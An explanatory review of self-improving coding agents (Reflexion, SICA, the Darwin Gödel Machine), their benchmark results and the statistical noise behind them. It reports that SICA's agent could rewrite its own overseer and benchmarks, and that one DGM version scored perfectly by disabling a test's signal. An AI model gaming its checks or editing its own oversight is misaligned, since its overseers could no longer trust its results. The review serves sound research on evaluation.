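# Self-improving coding agents with coder, reviewer and memory roles: results and failures

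## How coder, reviewer and memory form a self-improvement loop

A coding agent is software that uses a large language model to do programming work. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and uses the output to choose its next step. The model, whose weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed, only produces text. The code, prompts, tools and memory around it, together called the scaffold, turn that text into work on the project. A self-improving coding agent uses the record of its past work to change parts of this system, so that it handles later tasks differently.

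The scaffold alone can make a large difference to an agent's results. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of software repairs with an early scaffold and 28.3% with another, CodeR. People wrote both scaffolds, and self-improving agents are an attempt to hand that engineering to the agent. The idea is older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it back through the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite raised its expected future reward. Coding agents try an edit and look at the results instead of proving beforehand that it will help.

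Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a date parser that fails on leap years. The agent edits the parser and the test passes, which improves the program but leaves the agent unchanged. If the agent also writes itself a standing instruction to run the whole test suite before handing in any patch, and the scaffold loads that instruction at the start of every later task, the agent has made a self-edit, which is a change to its own scaffold. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) build their definition on this difference in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of 108 methods. That definition excludes well-known work such as AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, and Self-Refine, which has a model revise its own output, because neither improves the agent itself.

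The evidence for the two kinds of change also differs. A passing leap-year test is decent evidence that the new parser works, but almost no evidence that the new instruction helps, because the instruction will also affect projects the test doesn't cover. For example, it may do harm on a project whose test suite takes an hour.

Three roles recur in these systems. The coder is the model or agent that writes a change to a program or to the agent itself. The reviewer, which can be another model, a set of tests or a person, judges the change before the system keeps it. Memory is whatever persists between tasks and shapes later work. One model often fills two or all three roles under different prompts.

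### One round of the loop

Zhou and colleagues write the agent at round *t* as

Aₜ = (Sₜ, Hₜ, θₜ)

Sₜ stands for the assets, which are memory, skills (reusable procedures), tools and context. Hₜ is the architecture, which covers the code that runs the model and carries out its actions, the order of the work stages, and the division of labor among agents, if there are several. θₜ is the model's parameters, or weights. The scaffold is Sₜ and Hₜ together. Of the 108 methods, 51 mainly change the assets, 43 the architecture and 14 the parameters. These are ordered by how deep the change goes. It is easy to delete a bad note from a memory file, but hard even to find a bad lesson trained into the weights.

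A round starts with an attempt. The agent takes a task *q* in an environment *E*, and the run leaves three things behind:

(zₜ, τₜ, fₜ) = Execute(Aₜ, q, E)

The artifact zₜ is the patch or program. The trajectory τₜ is the record of searches, edits, commands and their output. The feedback fₜ includes test results, error messages, and perhaps a comment from a developer or another model. Execution results are the most common kind of feedback. Zhou and colleagues found that 99 of the 108 methods used them, while 43 used a model's judgment and 5 used a human's. Execution results are precise but narrow. For example, an import error may come from a missing package on the machine rather than from the code the agent just wrote.

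Next the system turns this experience into a proposal:

Ãₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ, τₜ, fₜ)

U is the update mechanism, usually a language model instructed to find what went wrong and suggest a fix. The tilde marks a candidate version of the agent that nobody has adopted yet. The same failed test can lead to quite different candidates, which might add a note in memory, a new debugging tool, an extra checking stage, or a training example.

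The reviewer then judges the candidate. It may read the edit, or run the edited agent on a set of tasks and compare scores. An acceptance rule converts that judgment into a decision:

Aₜ₊₁ = Ãₜ₊₁ if the rule accepts the candidate, and Aₜ if it does not

A rule for accepting edits can reject a useful edit, which loses some progress. It can also keep a harmful one, called a false acceptance, which is usually worse because every later round starts from the damaged agent. Some systems guard against this by keeping an archive of earlier versions, so that a later round can branch from one of them.

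Once a change is accepted and stored, it still has to affect a later run. A memory system may never retrieve the note it stored, or it may retrieve the note for a task where the model would have done the same thing anyway. Zhou and colleagues propose measuring the effect on behavior directly, as the distance between the old and new agents' action probabilities in the same situation. A distance above zero shows that the edit changed the agent's behavior in that situation, though not necessarily for the better.

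Systems also differ in how soon they change after a failure. Live-SWE-agent writes small tools for itself during a repair and uses them immediately. SWE-Exp draws lessons from an attempt and stores them once the repair has ended. AFlow searches for better workflows over repeated runs of a whole benchmark. A change made during a repair is based on a single unfinished attempt. Waiting longer provides more evidence but also gives the system more chances to overfit to the tasks used for selection.

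### What counts as self-improvement

Zhou and colleagues set four criteria for calling a coding agent self-evolving, their word for self-improving:

1. The change affects an identifiable part of the agent (its assets, architecture or parameters), and not just the program it is working on.
2. The system itself generates the change from coding experience and feedback.
3. The agent keeps the change and actually uses it in later work, within the same task or on other tasks.
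4. Using the change makes the agent more capable, more reliable or more efficient, as a comparison with the earlier agent under similar conditions shows.

The fourth does most of the work. A design document can settle the other three, or nearly, but this one needs an experiment, and the same mechanism might pass it on one kind of project and fail it on another. The quantity to estimate is the expected gain,

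ΔJₜ = E[ s(Aₜ₊₁, q; B) − s(Aₜ, q; B) ]

where *s* is the score on task *q*, *B* is a budget that both versions share, and the average runs over tasks and over the randomness of execution. The shared budget is there for a reason. An agent that gets three attempts will usually beat an agent that gets one, with or without any learning.

An agent's average score can also rise while it gets worse at some tasks. For example, an agent that solves 30 of 60 tasks might, after a self-edit, solve six new ones but fail four that it used to solve. Its score rises from 30 to 32, a gain of 3.3 percentage points, but the survey's regression rate, the share of tasks on which the agent got worse, is 4 in 60, or 6.7%.

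A benchmark can supply the failures that prompt self-edits, the scores used to select among those edits, and the final result. If the same tasks are used for all three, the agent may simply have adapted to those tasks. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask for separate sets, with the final test tasks held out from both proposal and selection. For example, *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) divides a benchmark's 89 tasks into 36 for development and 53 for the final test, with a similar mix of difficulty in each.

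### Reflexion, an early example

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first versions of this loop built with a language model. Its main results come from GPT-4, so it is now part of the field's history, but it has all the parts of the loop in a simple form.

An Actor writes a program and an Evaluator scores it. If the program fails, a Self-Reflection model uses the attempt and its score to write a short explanation in plain language of what went wrong and what to try instead. The explanation goes into memory, and the Actor sees it on the next attempt. The loop runs until the Evaluator passes the program or the attempts run out. Memory usually holds only one to three explanations, and just one for programming.

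For programming tasks, the Evaluator is a set of unit tests that the system writes itself. The model reads the task description and proposes tests. The system then discards any that are not valid code and keeps up to six. The resulting score can be called a self-score, because the system grades its own work with checks it controls. The benchmark's real tests run only at the end. In the experiment's main benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, each task is to write a short function from a written description.

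| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion | Wrong although own tests passed | Right although own tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1% | 40% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16% | 59% |

On a further set of 40 hard LeetCode problems, the score rose from 7.5% to 15%, or from three problems to six. On MBPP in Python, the loop lowered the score. Shinn and colleagues point to the tests the agent writes for itself. Programs that passed all of these tests were still wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval in Python. The loop ends when a program passes, so the agent submits the faulty program without trying again.

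That probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Reflexion helped on MBPP in Rust, which had the same rate of misleading passes. Stopping early also can't push the score below GPT-4's own, because the program submitted too soon is the one GPT-4 would have submitted anyway. The score can fall below GPT-4's only if the loop breaks correct programs, and the last column suggests how that happens. On MBPP in Python, 59% of the programs that failed the self-written tests were correct. The agent then reflected on an error that did not exist and rewrote working code. Some of the three-point drop may also be chance.

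Shinn and colleagues also tested the loop with parts removed on the 50 Rust problems. The full loop scored 68%, compared with 60% for the plain model. Removing the reflections erased this gain, and removing the tests lowered the score to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when a program was finished and kept changing it. The pattern makes sense, although each eight-point step is only four problems. A weaker model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without the loop.

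Reflexion provides limited evidence of lasting improvement. It uses its reflections to retry the same problem, and Zhou and colleagues warn against treating gains from such retries as evidence that a memory helps with unseen tasks. The reviewer judges only the program, and no step checks whether a reflection is true before it enters memory, so mistaken lessons can be stored along with good ones.

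### The benchmarks

Most of the scores in later work come from four benchmarks. Each can serve as an outside test, meaning an evaluation the agent can neither write nor see, only if the experimenters keep its tests out of the self-improvement loop.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. Software developers screened the tasks for fairness. The agent gets the report and the code, and its patch must pass hidden tests. Some check the fix, and others check for regressions, meaning things that worked before and no longer do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting the score because 59.4% of the 138 hard tasks it audited had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, and because every leading model it probed could reproduce some of the solutions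 or task texts from memory.

Polyglot is a benchmark from the makers of the coding tool Aider. Aider (2024) ran seven models on 697 exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and kept the 225 that three or fewer models solved. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model that fails its first attempt sees the unit-test results and gets a second attempt, so the score partly reflects skill at repairing code. The best model at launch solved 61.7% of the exercises, and Steel.dev's copy of the leaderboard lists several later models above 70%.

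Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks such as compiling code, configuring a system or training a model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as a combination of an instruction, an isolated computing environment, a test suite and a reference solution. The Terminal-Bench (2026) team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 to make version 2.1. By October 2026, the top score on version 2.1 had reached 87.64%, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). On the first release of Terminal-Bench 3.0, which had 74 harder tasks, the best models scored about 34%.

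*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a growing collection of problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces programming contests. Each problem has a release date, so experimenters can limit a test to problems published after a model's training data ends. This is needed because several models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after their training had ended.

### How much of a gain is noise

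Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. This variation between tests of one agent on the same tasks is called evaluation noise, and it is larger than most people expect.

Take the agent that solves 30 of 60 tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an average score s̄ over *n* pass-or-fail tasks as

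√( s̄(1 − s̄) / n ) = √( 0.5 × 0.5 / 60 ) ≈ 0.065

The standard error for an agent that solves half of 60 tasks is about 6.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%. The difference between two such scores, measured independently, has a standard error of √(6.5² + 6.5²), or about 9 points. The second agent would have to solve about 11 more of the 60 tasks for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

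Part of the 6.5 points comes from which tasks are in the set, and that part largely cancels when the old and new agents attempt the same 60 tasks and the analyst compares them task by task. The rest comes from randomness in the answers and does not cancel. If the chances of solving each task are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, an assumption Miller uses for illustration, this randomness accounts for two thirds of the variance. For 60 tasks, that leaves a standard error of about 5.3 points per run.

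Under the same assumption, an edit that does nothing will beat the old score about 45% of the time, so a rule that keeps any edit with a higher score will keep nearly half of the useless ones. The problem gets worse when the agent tries many variants and picks the best. If it scores twenty useless variants once each, the highest score will be about 60% on average, even though the true rate is 50%.

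More tasks and repeated runs both make an agent's measured score more precise. Four runs per task cut the run-to-run error by half, to about 2.6 points, but only more tasks reduce the uncertainty about how the agent would do on other tasks. Ranking whole methods of self-improvement requires repeating the entire search, because the search is random too. Published comparisons of models often ignore these sources of error. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for this kind of statistical analysis, reanalyzed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were not statistically significant.

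### Four questions for every case

Systems of this kind go by many names and draw their diagrams differently, but four questions make them comparable.

The model that does the coding work may also write the change to the agent, or a separate model may have the sole job of editing the agent.

In Reflexion, the model that wrote the program also wrote the tests used to review it, so a misreading of the task could end up in both.

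A reflection kept for one more attempt can do far less damage than a rule that every later task will load.

An edit may be kept because a person approves it, its score passes a fixed threshold, or a group of models votes for it. Reflexion keeps its reflections without any such approval step.

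## SICA: an agent that edits its own code

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) rewrites its own scaffold, the program around its model, whereas Reflexion only stores short notes for its next attempt. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) gave a coding agent its own Python codebase to work on and had it produce 15 successive new versions of itself. The score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. The weights of the underlying models stayed fixed, so any real gain had to come from the scaffold.

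### One agent in place of two

SICA's loop comes from an earlier project in which the agent making improvements was separate from the agents being improved. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) used a "meta agent" to write other agents, which then solved the tasks. In the main case study, on visual logic puzzles, the meta agent ran on GPT-4 and the agents it wrote ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. Each new agent was a single function called "forward" that takes a task and returns an answer. The meta agent checked each design twice for novelty, then the system scored it on validation questions and added the result to an archive, which the meta agent read before writing the next agent. The meta agent's own program stayed the same through all 25 rounds.

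In SICA, the agent that solves the benchmark tasks also edits its own code, with no separate meta agent. It can change all of that code, including tools, prompts and sub-agents. Robeyns and colleagues expected coding agents to be the first to manage this, because an agent is software. A better file editor, for example, should help the agent with both bug reports and its next self-edit. It is hard to tell from their results whether gains compounded in this way, because the results measure how well each version solves tasks, not how good its self-edits are.

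### One round of the loop

1. The newest version attempts every benchmark task.
2. The system stores its code and results in the archive.
3. The version with the best overall result so far studies the archive and edits its own code.
4. The edited copy becomes the newest version, and the loop starts again.

SICA selects versions greedily, building on a self-edit only if the resulting version scores higher than every earlier one. A version that falls short stays in the archive with its scores, but the next edit starts from the best earlier version. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system, branches from lower-scoring versions as well as the best one.

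Robeyns and colleagues published the log of one self-edit, in which the main agent delegated all the work to sub-agents. It first called an "archive explorer", which compared earlier versions, looked at the tasks they had handled best and worst, and recommended a tool for summarizing changes to files. A "software developer", the coder here, wrote the tool and its tests, then fixed bugs until the tests passed. The main agent then called a second software developer to check the work.

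This reviewer tried to run the whole edited agent, but the command failed after two minutes. It then tested only the new tool with a short script, which worked, and the main agent finished the job. The review therefore showed that the tool ran, but not that the edited agent could use it. The two developers were also copies of the same sub-agent, so they were probably prone to missing the same errors. The edit took about ten minutes and cost roughly $6 in model fees.

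A monitoring model called the overseer runs alongside the agents. It reads a log of messages, tool calls and sub-agents, and looks for loops, stalled work and drift from the assigned task. It can insert a warning into an agent's context and cancel the agent if the warning doesn't help. During self-edits only, if the agent tries out a new tool through its own running process, the overseer must tell it to launch a fresh copy or write a test script instead. The benchmarks, rather than the overseer, measure the value of an edit.

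The agent could change both of these checks, since the overseer is part of the code it may rewrite and two of the benchmarks are defined in the same codebase. None of the self-edits that Robeyns and colleagues list changed either check, but the design relies on the agent not changing them.

The archive is SICA's memory. It holds each version's code, its result on every problem, detailed traces and a log of the editing session, according to Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, a copy of the project's documentation. A failed edit can in principle serve as a warning, but Robeyns and colleagues found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a poor first idea could lower the quality of a whole run. The main run's list of fourteen self-edits is consistent with this influence, since ten concern editing files or displaying changes to them and the other four concern finding things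 in code.

### How SICA ranks its versions

The ranking uses a utility function that rewards speed and low cost as well as correct answers:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))

The score runs from 0 to 1. If the agent hits the 300-second limit on a task, the system stops it and halves U for that task.

Versions 12 and 14 from the main run make a good example. The calculation below weights the four benchmarks equally and ignores timeouts.

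| | Version 12 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.593 | 0.620 |
| Average cost per task | $1.58 | $2.20 |
| Average time per task | 103.9 s | 117.1 s |
| Score term | 0.296 | 0.310 |
| Cost term | 0.211 | 0.195 |
| Time term | 0.163 | 0.152 |
| **Utility** | **0.670** | **0.657** |

Version 14 scored 53% on the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 44% for version 12. But version 12 ranks higher overall because it was cheaper and faster, so on these averages it would have made the next self-edit. Timeouts could change this ranking.

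An agent can get half of the maximum utility without solving anything. One that gave up instantly on every task at no cost would get 0.5, the same as an agent that solved every task but spent $10 and nearly five minutes on each. An agent that solved a task for $2 but hit the time limit would get only 0.35. SICA shows no sign of having learned to give up, but the formula pushes it toward quick work, and most of its self-edits were attempts to save time or tokens.

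### The rise from 17% to 53%

The main run used four sets of tasks: 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 from LiveCodeBench, and two sets that Robeyns and colleagues built. In one of these, the agent had to reproduce a real edit to a file, and in the other it had to find where a project defines a given symbol, such as a function name. Most of the agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a "reasoning" sub-agent ran on OpenAI's o3-mini.

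The whole run cost about $7,000, most of it for testing. Tasks cost about $2 each on average, so one pass over the SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench tasks cost about $200, while the self-edit in the published log cost roughly $6.

The table shows the starting agent, the three largest jumps on SWE-bench with the version just before each, and the final version.

| Version | Latest self-edit | SWE-bench Verified | File editing | Symbol location | LiveCodeBench |
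|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 17% | 82% | 35% | 65% |
| 3 | File editor that uses diffs (records of changed lines) | 22% | 82% | 33% | 64% |
| 4 | Simpler tests for the diff checker | 38% | 88% | 31% | 54% |
| 8 | Shorter diff output | 27% | 93% | 33% | 64% |
| 9 | Symbol locator that parses code | 47% | 88% | 40% | 61% |
| 13 | Less context around each diff | 27% | 86% | 40% | 61% |
| 14 | Faster parsing in the symbol locator | 53% | 94% | 34% | 67% |
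| 15 | Not listed | 51% | 91% | 40% | 71% |

File editing improved because the first agent could change a file only by rewriting it in full, which is slow and uses many tokens, and its early self-edits gave it better ways to do this. The symbol locator in version 9 is also a plausible improvement. It parses a file into a syntax tree to find where a name is defined, which helps when fixing bugs in a large project, and the symbol score rose in the same round.

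The other two jumps are harder to attribute to the edits listed beside them. Version 4 gained 16 points, or eight tasks, after an edit meant to make the agent's own tests easier to maintain. Version 14 gained 26 points after an edit to the symbol locator, but its score for locating symbols fell. Each version also descends from the best one so far, which may not be the one just before it, so the difference between neighboring rows may not show the effect of a single edit. The scores are not plain counts from one pass over the full set either, because 17% of 50 tasks is eight and a half tasks. Averaging, partial credit or dropped tasks could explain the fraction.

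Scores on some tasks barely improved. The LiveCodeBench score rose from 65% to 71% by the last version, after falling as low as 54%. Symbol location scores stayed between 31% and 43%. Robeyns and colleagues attribute this partly to bad data, because some symbols belonged to libraries that weren't installed.

Robeyns and colleagues also ran SICA on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found little improvement. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini alone scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond, while the starting agent averaged 76% across the two. The main agent often just passed the question to o3-mini. They suspect that some of the reasoning aids SICA added interrupted a model that already reasoned well by itself.

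### Testing the claim

SICA's starting score of 17% is low for this model. Anthropic tested the same upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple hand-written scaffold with a shell tool and a file-editing tool, and it solved 49% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Many of its successful runs took hundreds of turns, while SICA had five minutes per task and at first no efficient way to edit a file. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit probably lowered the early scores, and that much of the initial gain came from faster editing and lower cost.

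The comparison isn't exact, because SICA worked under tighter limits, on fewer tasks and with help from o3-mini. But on 50 tasks, 53% and 49% are statistically indistinguishable. SICA seems to have started with a handicap and improved to about the level of a good, simple scaffold written by people. That is a real achievement for an agent working on its own code, but it isn't evidence that SICA can find designs that people would miss.

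Chance can't explain the whole rise, which is about four times the standard error of the difference. But luck probably raised the 53%, because it is the highest of 16 noisy scores. Versions 0 to 3 averaged 17.5% and versions 9 to 15 averaged about 45%, so the true gain on these tasks is probably closer to 27 points.

It is less clear how much of that would carry over to other tasks, because the headline result came from the same 50 tasks that prompted the self-edits and helped select among them. Hu and colleagues had kept the final test separate. In their puzzle experiment, they searched with 20 validation questions and reported results on 60 others, running each set five times to reduce noise.

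In an experiment from *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026), an agent evolved and selected its instructions on the same set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. It scored 100% on those tasks but 66.7% on test tasks, so the shared set overstated its performance by 33 points. When the selection used held-out tasks instead, the test score was 67.3%, which suggests that sharing the tasks barely harmed the agent's actual performance.

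SICA's inflation is probably much smaller, because its listed self-edits are general tools and nothing in them looks like a stored answer to a particular bug report. The tools may still suit the benchmark better than programming in general. All of SWE-bench Verified is in Python, and Robeyns and colleagues suggest that the agent may have exploited this when it wrote its symbol locator. The other 450 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would have been a natural outside test. At the run's average cost per task, running the first and best versions on all of them would have added less than $2,000 to a $7,000 experiment.

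There is no published independent rerun of the original experiment. Later papers tend to repeat its figures, as *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) does in its survey of related work. The closest test comes from the developers of a competing method, who ran SICA's search with GPT-5 models and a different starting agent. The score on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 40% to 50%, a gain of six tasks, which is well within the noise. The search also broke down partway through because its prompts outgrew the model's context window. The project's documentation lists variation between runs as an unsolved problem, so one successful run is weak evidence of what a second would find.

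These results are from 2025, and newer models score much higher. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026, using a scaffold whose only tool is the command line. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum. Some of the increase may come from training data that contains the solutions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 95.0% on Verified but 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, which is less vulnerable to this problem. Even so, current models no longer need a special file editor or symbol locator to do well on the tasks SICA trained itself on, and a similar search today would need harder tasks to learn anything.

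## The Darwin Gödel Machine and what its public logs show

SICA makes every self-edit from the best version found so far, so it never builds on a version with a useful idea but a mediocre score. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) can build on almost any working version. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran it for 80 rounds, and the best agent's score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. They also published the logs of their runs. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, later used those logs to check whether the edits fixed the failures that prompted them, which a final score can't show.

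### How DGM makes a new version

The first agent is deliberately simple. It combines a fixed-weight language model with two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that can only view or overwrite whole files. The archive initially contains only this agent.

Each round begins with the choice of a parent, the version that will edit its own code. DGM gives every version in the archive a weight and picks parents at random in proportion to it:

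w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the version's score, from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of working children it already has. The first factor is larger for versions with high scores, and the second is larger for versions with few working children. A version that scores 50% and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so it is more likely to be the next parent. A version that scores 20% and has no children still gets about 0.05.

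The system then usually draws one task at random from those the parent failed. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of the failed attempt, the patch and the results of the benchmark's hidden tests. It then writes a feature request, under instructions to suggest a general improvement rather than a fix for one bug or project. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives only this request, not the failed task, and carries it out in a copy of its own code.

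The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version in stages to save money, because running 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350 per version. Each version first tries 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a version that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two tries another 140. Even so, one full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

A version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, whatever its score. The score only affects how often the system picks it as a parent. In the best agent's ancestry, two versions scored worse than their parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

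The coder's job is split between o1, which decides what to change, and the parent, which writes the change. The benchmark's tests are the reviewer, and the archive is the memory. Unlike SICA's agent, a DGM agent can't edit the code that chooses parents and manages the archive. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits. In the public code repository, they warn that programs written by the agent may behave destructively even if they aren't malicious.

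### Scores, transfer and ablations

The 30-point gain on SWE-bench is far too large to be chance, though the best score among several dozen versions will include some luck. All 200 tasks come from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and about three quarters come from the web framework Django. OpenHands, an open-source agent written by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model. As with SICA, the search started with an agent that performed well below what the model could do and ended with one that did about as well as agents people had already written.

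On Polyglot, where the agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve tasks, the best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search. Zhang and colleagues then tested the first and best agents on the full benchmark, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. It is normal for the best agent to score lower there, because it was chosen for its high score on the search tasks. The 16.5-point gain on the full benchmark is still about four standard errors.

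They also moved the best agents to a different benchmark or a different model.

| Agent from | Tested on | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench run | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot run | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench run | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench run | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot run | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
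| Polyglot run | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The first row is the best evidence in the paper because it tests the edits outside the benchmark they evolved on. The SWE-bench run used no Polyglot tasks, yet its best agent did twice as well on Polyglot as the starting agent, and nearly as well as the agent that evolved on Polyglot.

The Polyglot agent's results only weakly support Zhang and colleagues' view that the results as a whole show general improvement. With either Claude model, the agent gained about three exercises out of 225, which is within the noise, and on SWE-bench it gained only nine tasks out of 200. Most of what the Polyglot run found seems to have helped o3-mini in particular.

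The ablations, which are runs with one part of the system changed or removed, test which parts matter.

| Variant | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best version, as SICA does | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit, as in ADAS | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress because a bad edit became the starting point for everything after it. The evidence for self-improvement comes from the comparison with the fixed editor. Both systems select from an archive, but in the full DGM the agents doing the editing also improve, so the 11-point gap on SWE-bench could mean that better agents write better edits.

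That gap comes from one search of each kind. Zhang and colleagues repeated full DGM three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests the results there are fairly stable. But they report no repeats of the ablations or the SWE-bench run. Each run with a fixed editor or without an archive was also cheaper, at about $10,000, less than half the cost of full DGM.

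### The agent adds a reviewer and a history

The best SWE-bench agent differs from the first one by a short series of edits. An early edit rejects any patch that is empty or changes only test files, and makes the agent try again. Two more let the file editor show a range of lines and replace an exact piece of text. Another summarizes the older part of a conversation when the whole conversation gets too long for the model.

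The last edits give the agent something like the coder, reviewer and memory roles inside a single task. It writes up to three candidate patches, runs the project's existing tests on each, and keeps the patch with the best result. A language model chooses among patches that tie. A further edit gives the agent the earlier patches and their test results on each new attempt. This history disappears when the task ends, so it is closer to Reflexion's notes than to a lasting memory. The agent also seems to have had help, since its code already contained functions for running tests and breaking ties before these edits used them.

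Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much each feature contributed. Some of the gain probably comes from extra attempts, since the first agent tried each task once and the last could try three times. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run. The comparison therefore doesn't meet Zhou and colleagues' condition that the old and new agents share a budget.

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues used DGM to reduce a fault in which the model reported results from tools it had never called. One version got a perfect score by disabling the signal the test relied on, which left the fault in place.

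### Three ways to measure a single edit

A rising best score could have very different explanations. The agent may understand its failures and fix them. It may make edits that help in general, regardless of which failure it was shown. Or it may make edits of mixed quality, with the good ones selected by benchmark score.

DGM picks the failed task at random, which He saw makes the first account testable. If the chosen task doesn't influence the edit, the edit should fix that task about as often as any other task the parent failed. The idea comes from a 1943 experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, who tested whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or before they are exposed to it.

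He defines three quantities for an edit. Let *F* be the set of tasks the parent failed, *e* the failure that prompted the edit, and *N* the number of tasks in the test. Y(t) is 1 if the edited agent solves task *t* and 0 otherwise.

- **Directedness** is Y(e) minus the average of Y over the parent's other failures. It is positive, on average, if edits repair the failure that prompted them more often than other failures.
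- **Category-level spread** is the repair rate for other failures in the same category as *e*, minus the rate for failures in other categories. A category might be a programming language or a project.
- **Net score change** is the number of failures repaired minus the number of correct answers broken, divided by *N*.

Suppose a parent attempts 20 tasks and fails 11. The system draws a Django failure, and four of the other ten failures are also in Django. The edited agent solves the drawn task, one of the four other Django tasks and one of the six tasks outside Django. It fails two tasks that the parent had solved.

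| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Directedness | 1 − 2/10 | +0.80 |
| Category-level spread | 1/4 − 1/6 | +0.08 |
| Net score change | (3 − 2) / 20 | +0.05 |

One edit can't establish whether the failure shown made a difference, because a task drawn at random from the 11 failures would be one of the three repaired tasks 3/11 of the time. Adding up these chances over many edits gives the number of repaired targets to expect if the failure shown made no difference.

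Directedness also doesn't measure how useful an edit is. An edit that makes every failed task easier by the same amount has a directedness of zero, but it could still be the best edit of the run. A directed edit can lower the score if it breaks more than it fixes.

### Twelve repairs where chance predicts 16

He studied six public runs: full DGM, the version with a fixed editor, and the version without an archive, each on both benchmarks. In these runs, 145 self-edits were prompted by a failed task and produced a working agent that was tested on the same task. Twelve of those agents solved it, compared with the 16.4 expected by chance.

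The edits repaired 8.3% of the failures that prompted them and 11.6% of the parent agents' other failures. The difference of −3.3 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to +2.0, so there is no sign that edits were more likely to repair the failures that prompted them than other failures, and no good evidence that they were less likely to. In the main SWE-bench run, which produced the 50.0% score, none of the 23 eligible edits repaired the failure that prompted it.

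The test could miss a small effect. By He's estimate, it would detect a true advantage of 6 points about 72% of the time and one of 10 points about 96% of the time. A 10-point advantage, which would roughly double the repair rate, is unlikely given the data.

The edits weren't aimed at a broader group of related failures either. A failure in a Rust exercise, for instance, might lead to an edit that improves the handling of Rust in general. On Polyglot, the repair rate for other failures in the target's language was 6.0 points higher than for failures in other languages, but random draws would have produced a gap of 5.4 points. On SWE-bench, where He grouped the tasks by project, there was no sign of an effect.

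DGM's design makes this result less surprising. o1 is instructed to propose something general, and the agent that writes the code is never shown the failure. Early in the SWE-bench run, three failures from two different projects led to the same proposal, for an editor that can change a range of lines without rewriting the file. This was good advice, but anyone watching the agent work on almost any task might have given it. The wording of a proposal was closer to the bug report for the failure that prompted it than to the report for another randomly chosen failure 58% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

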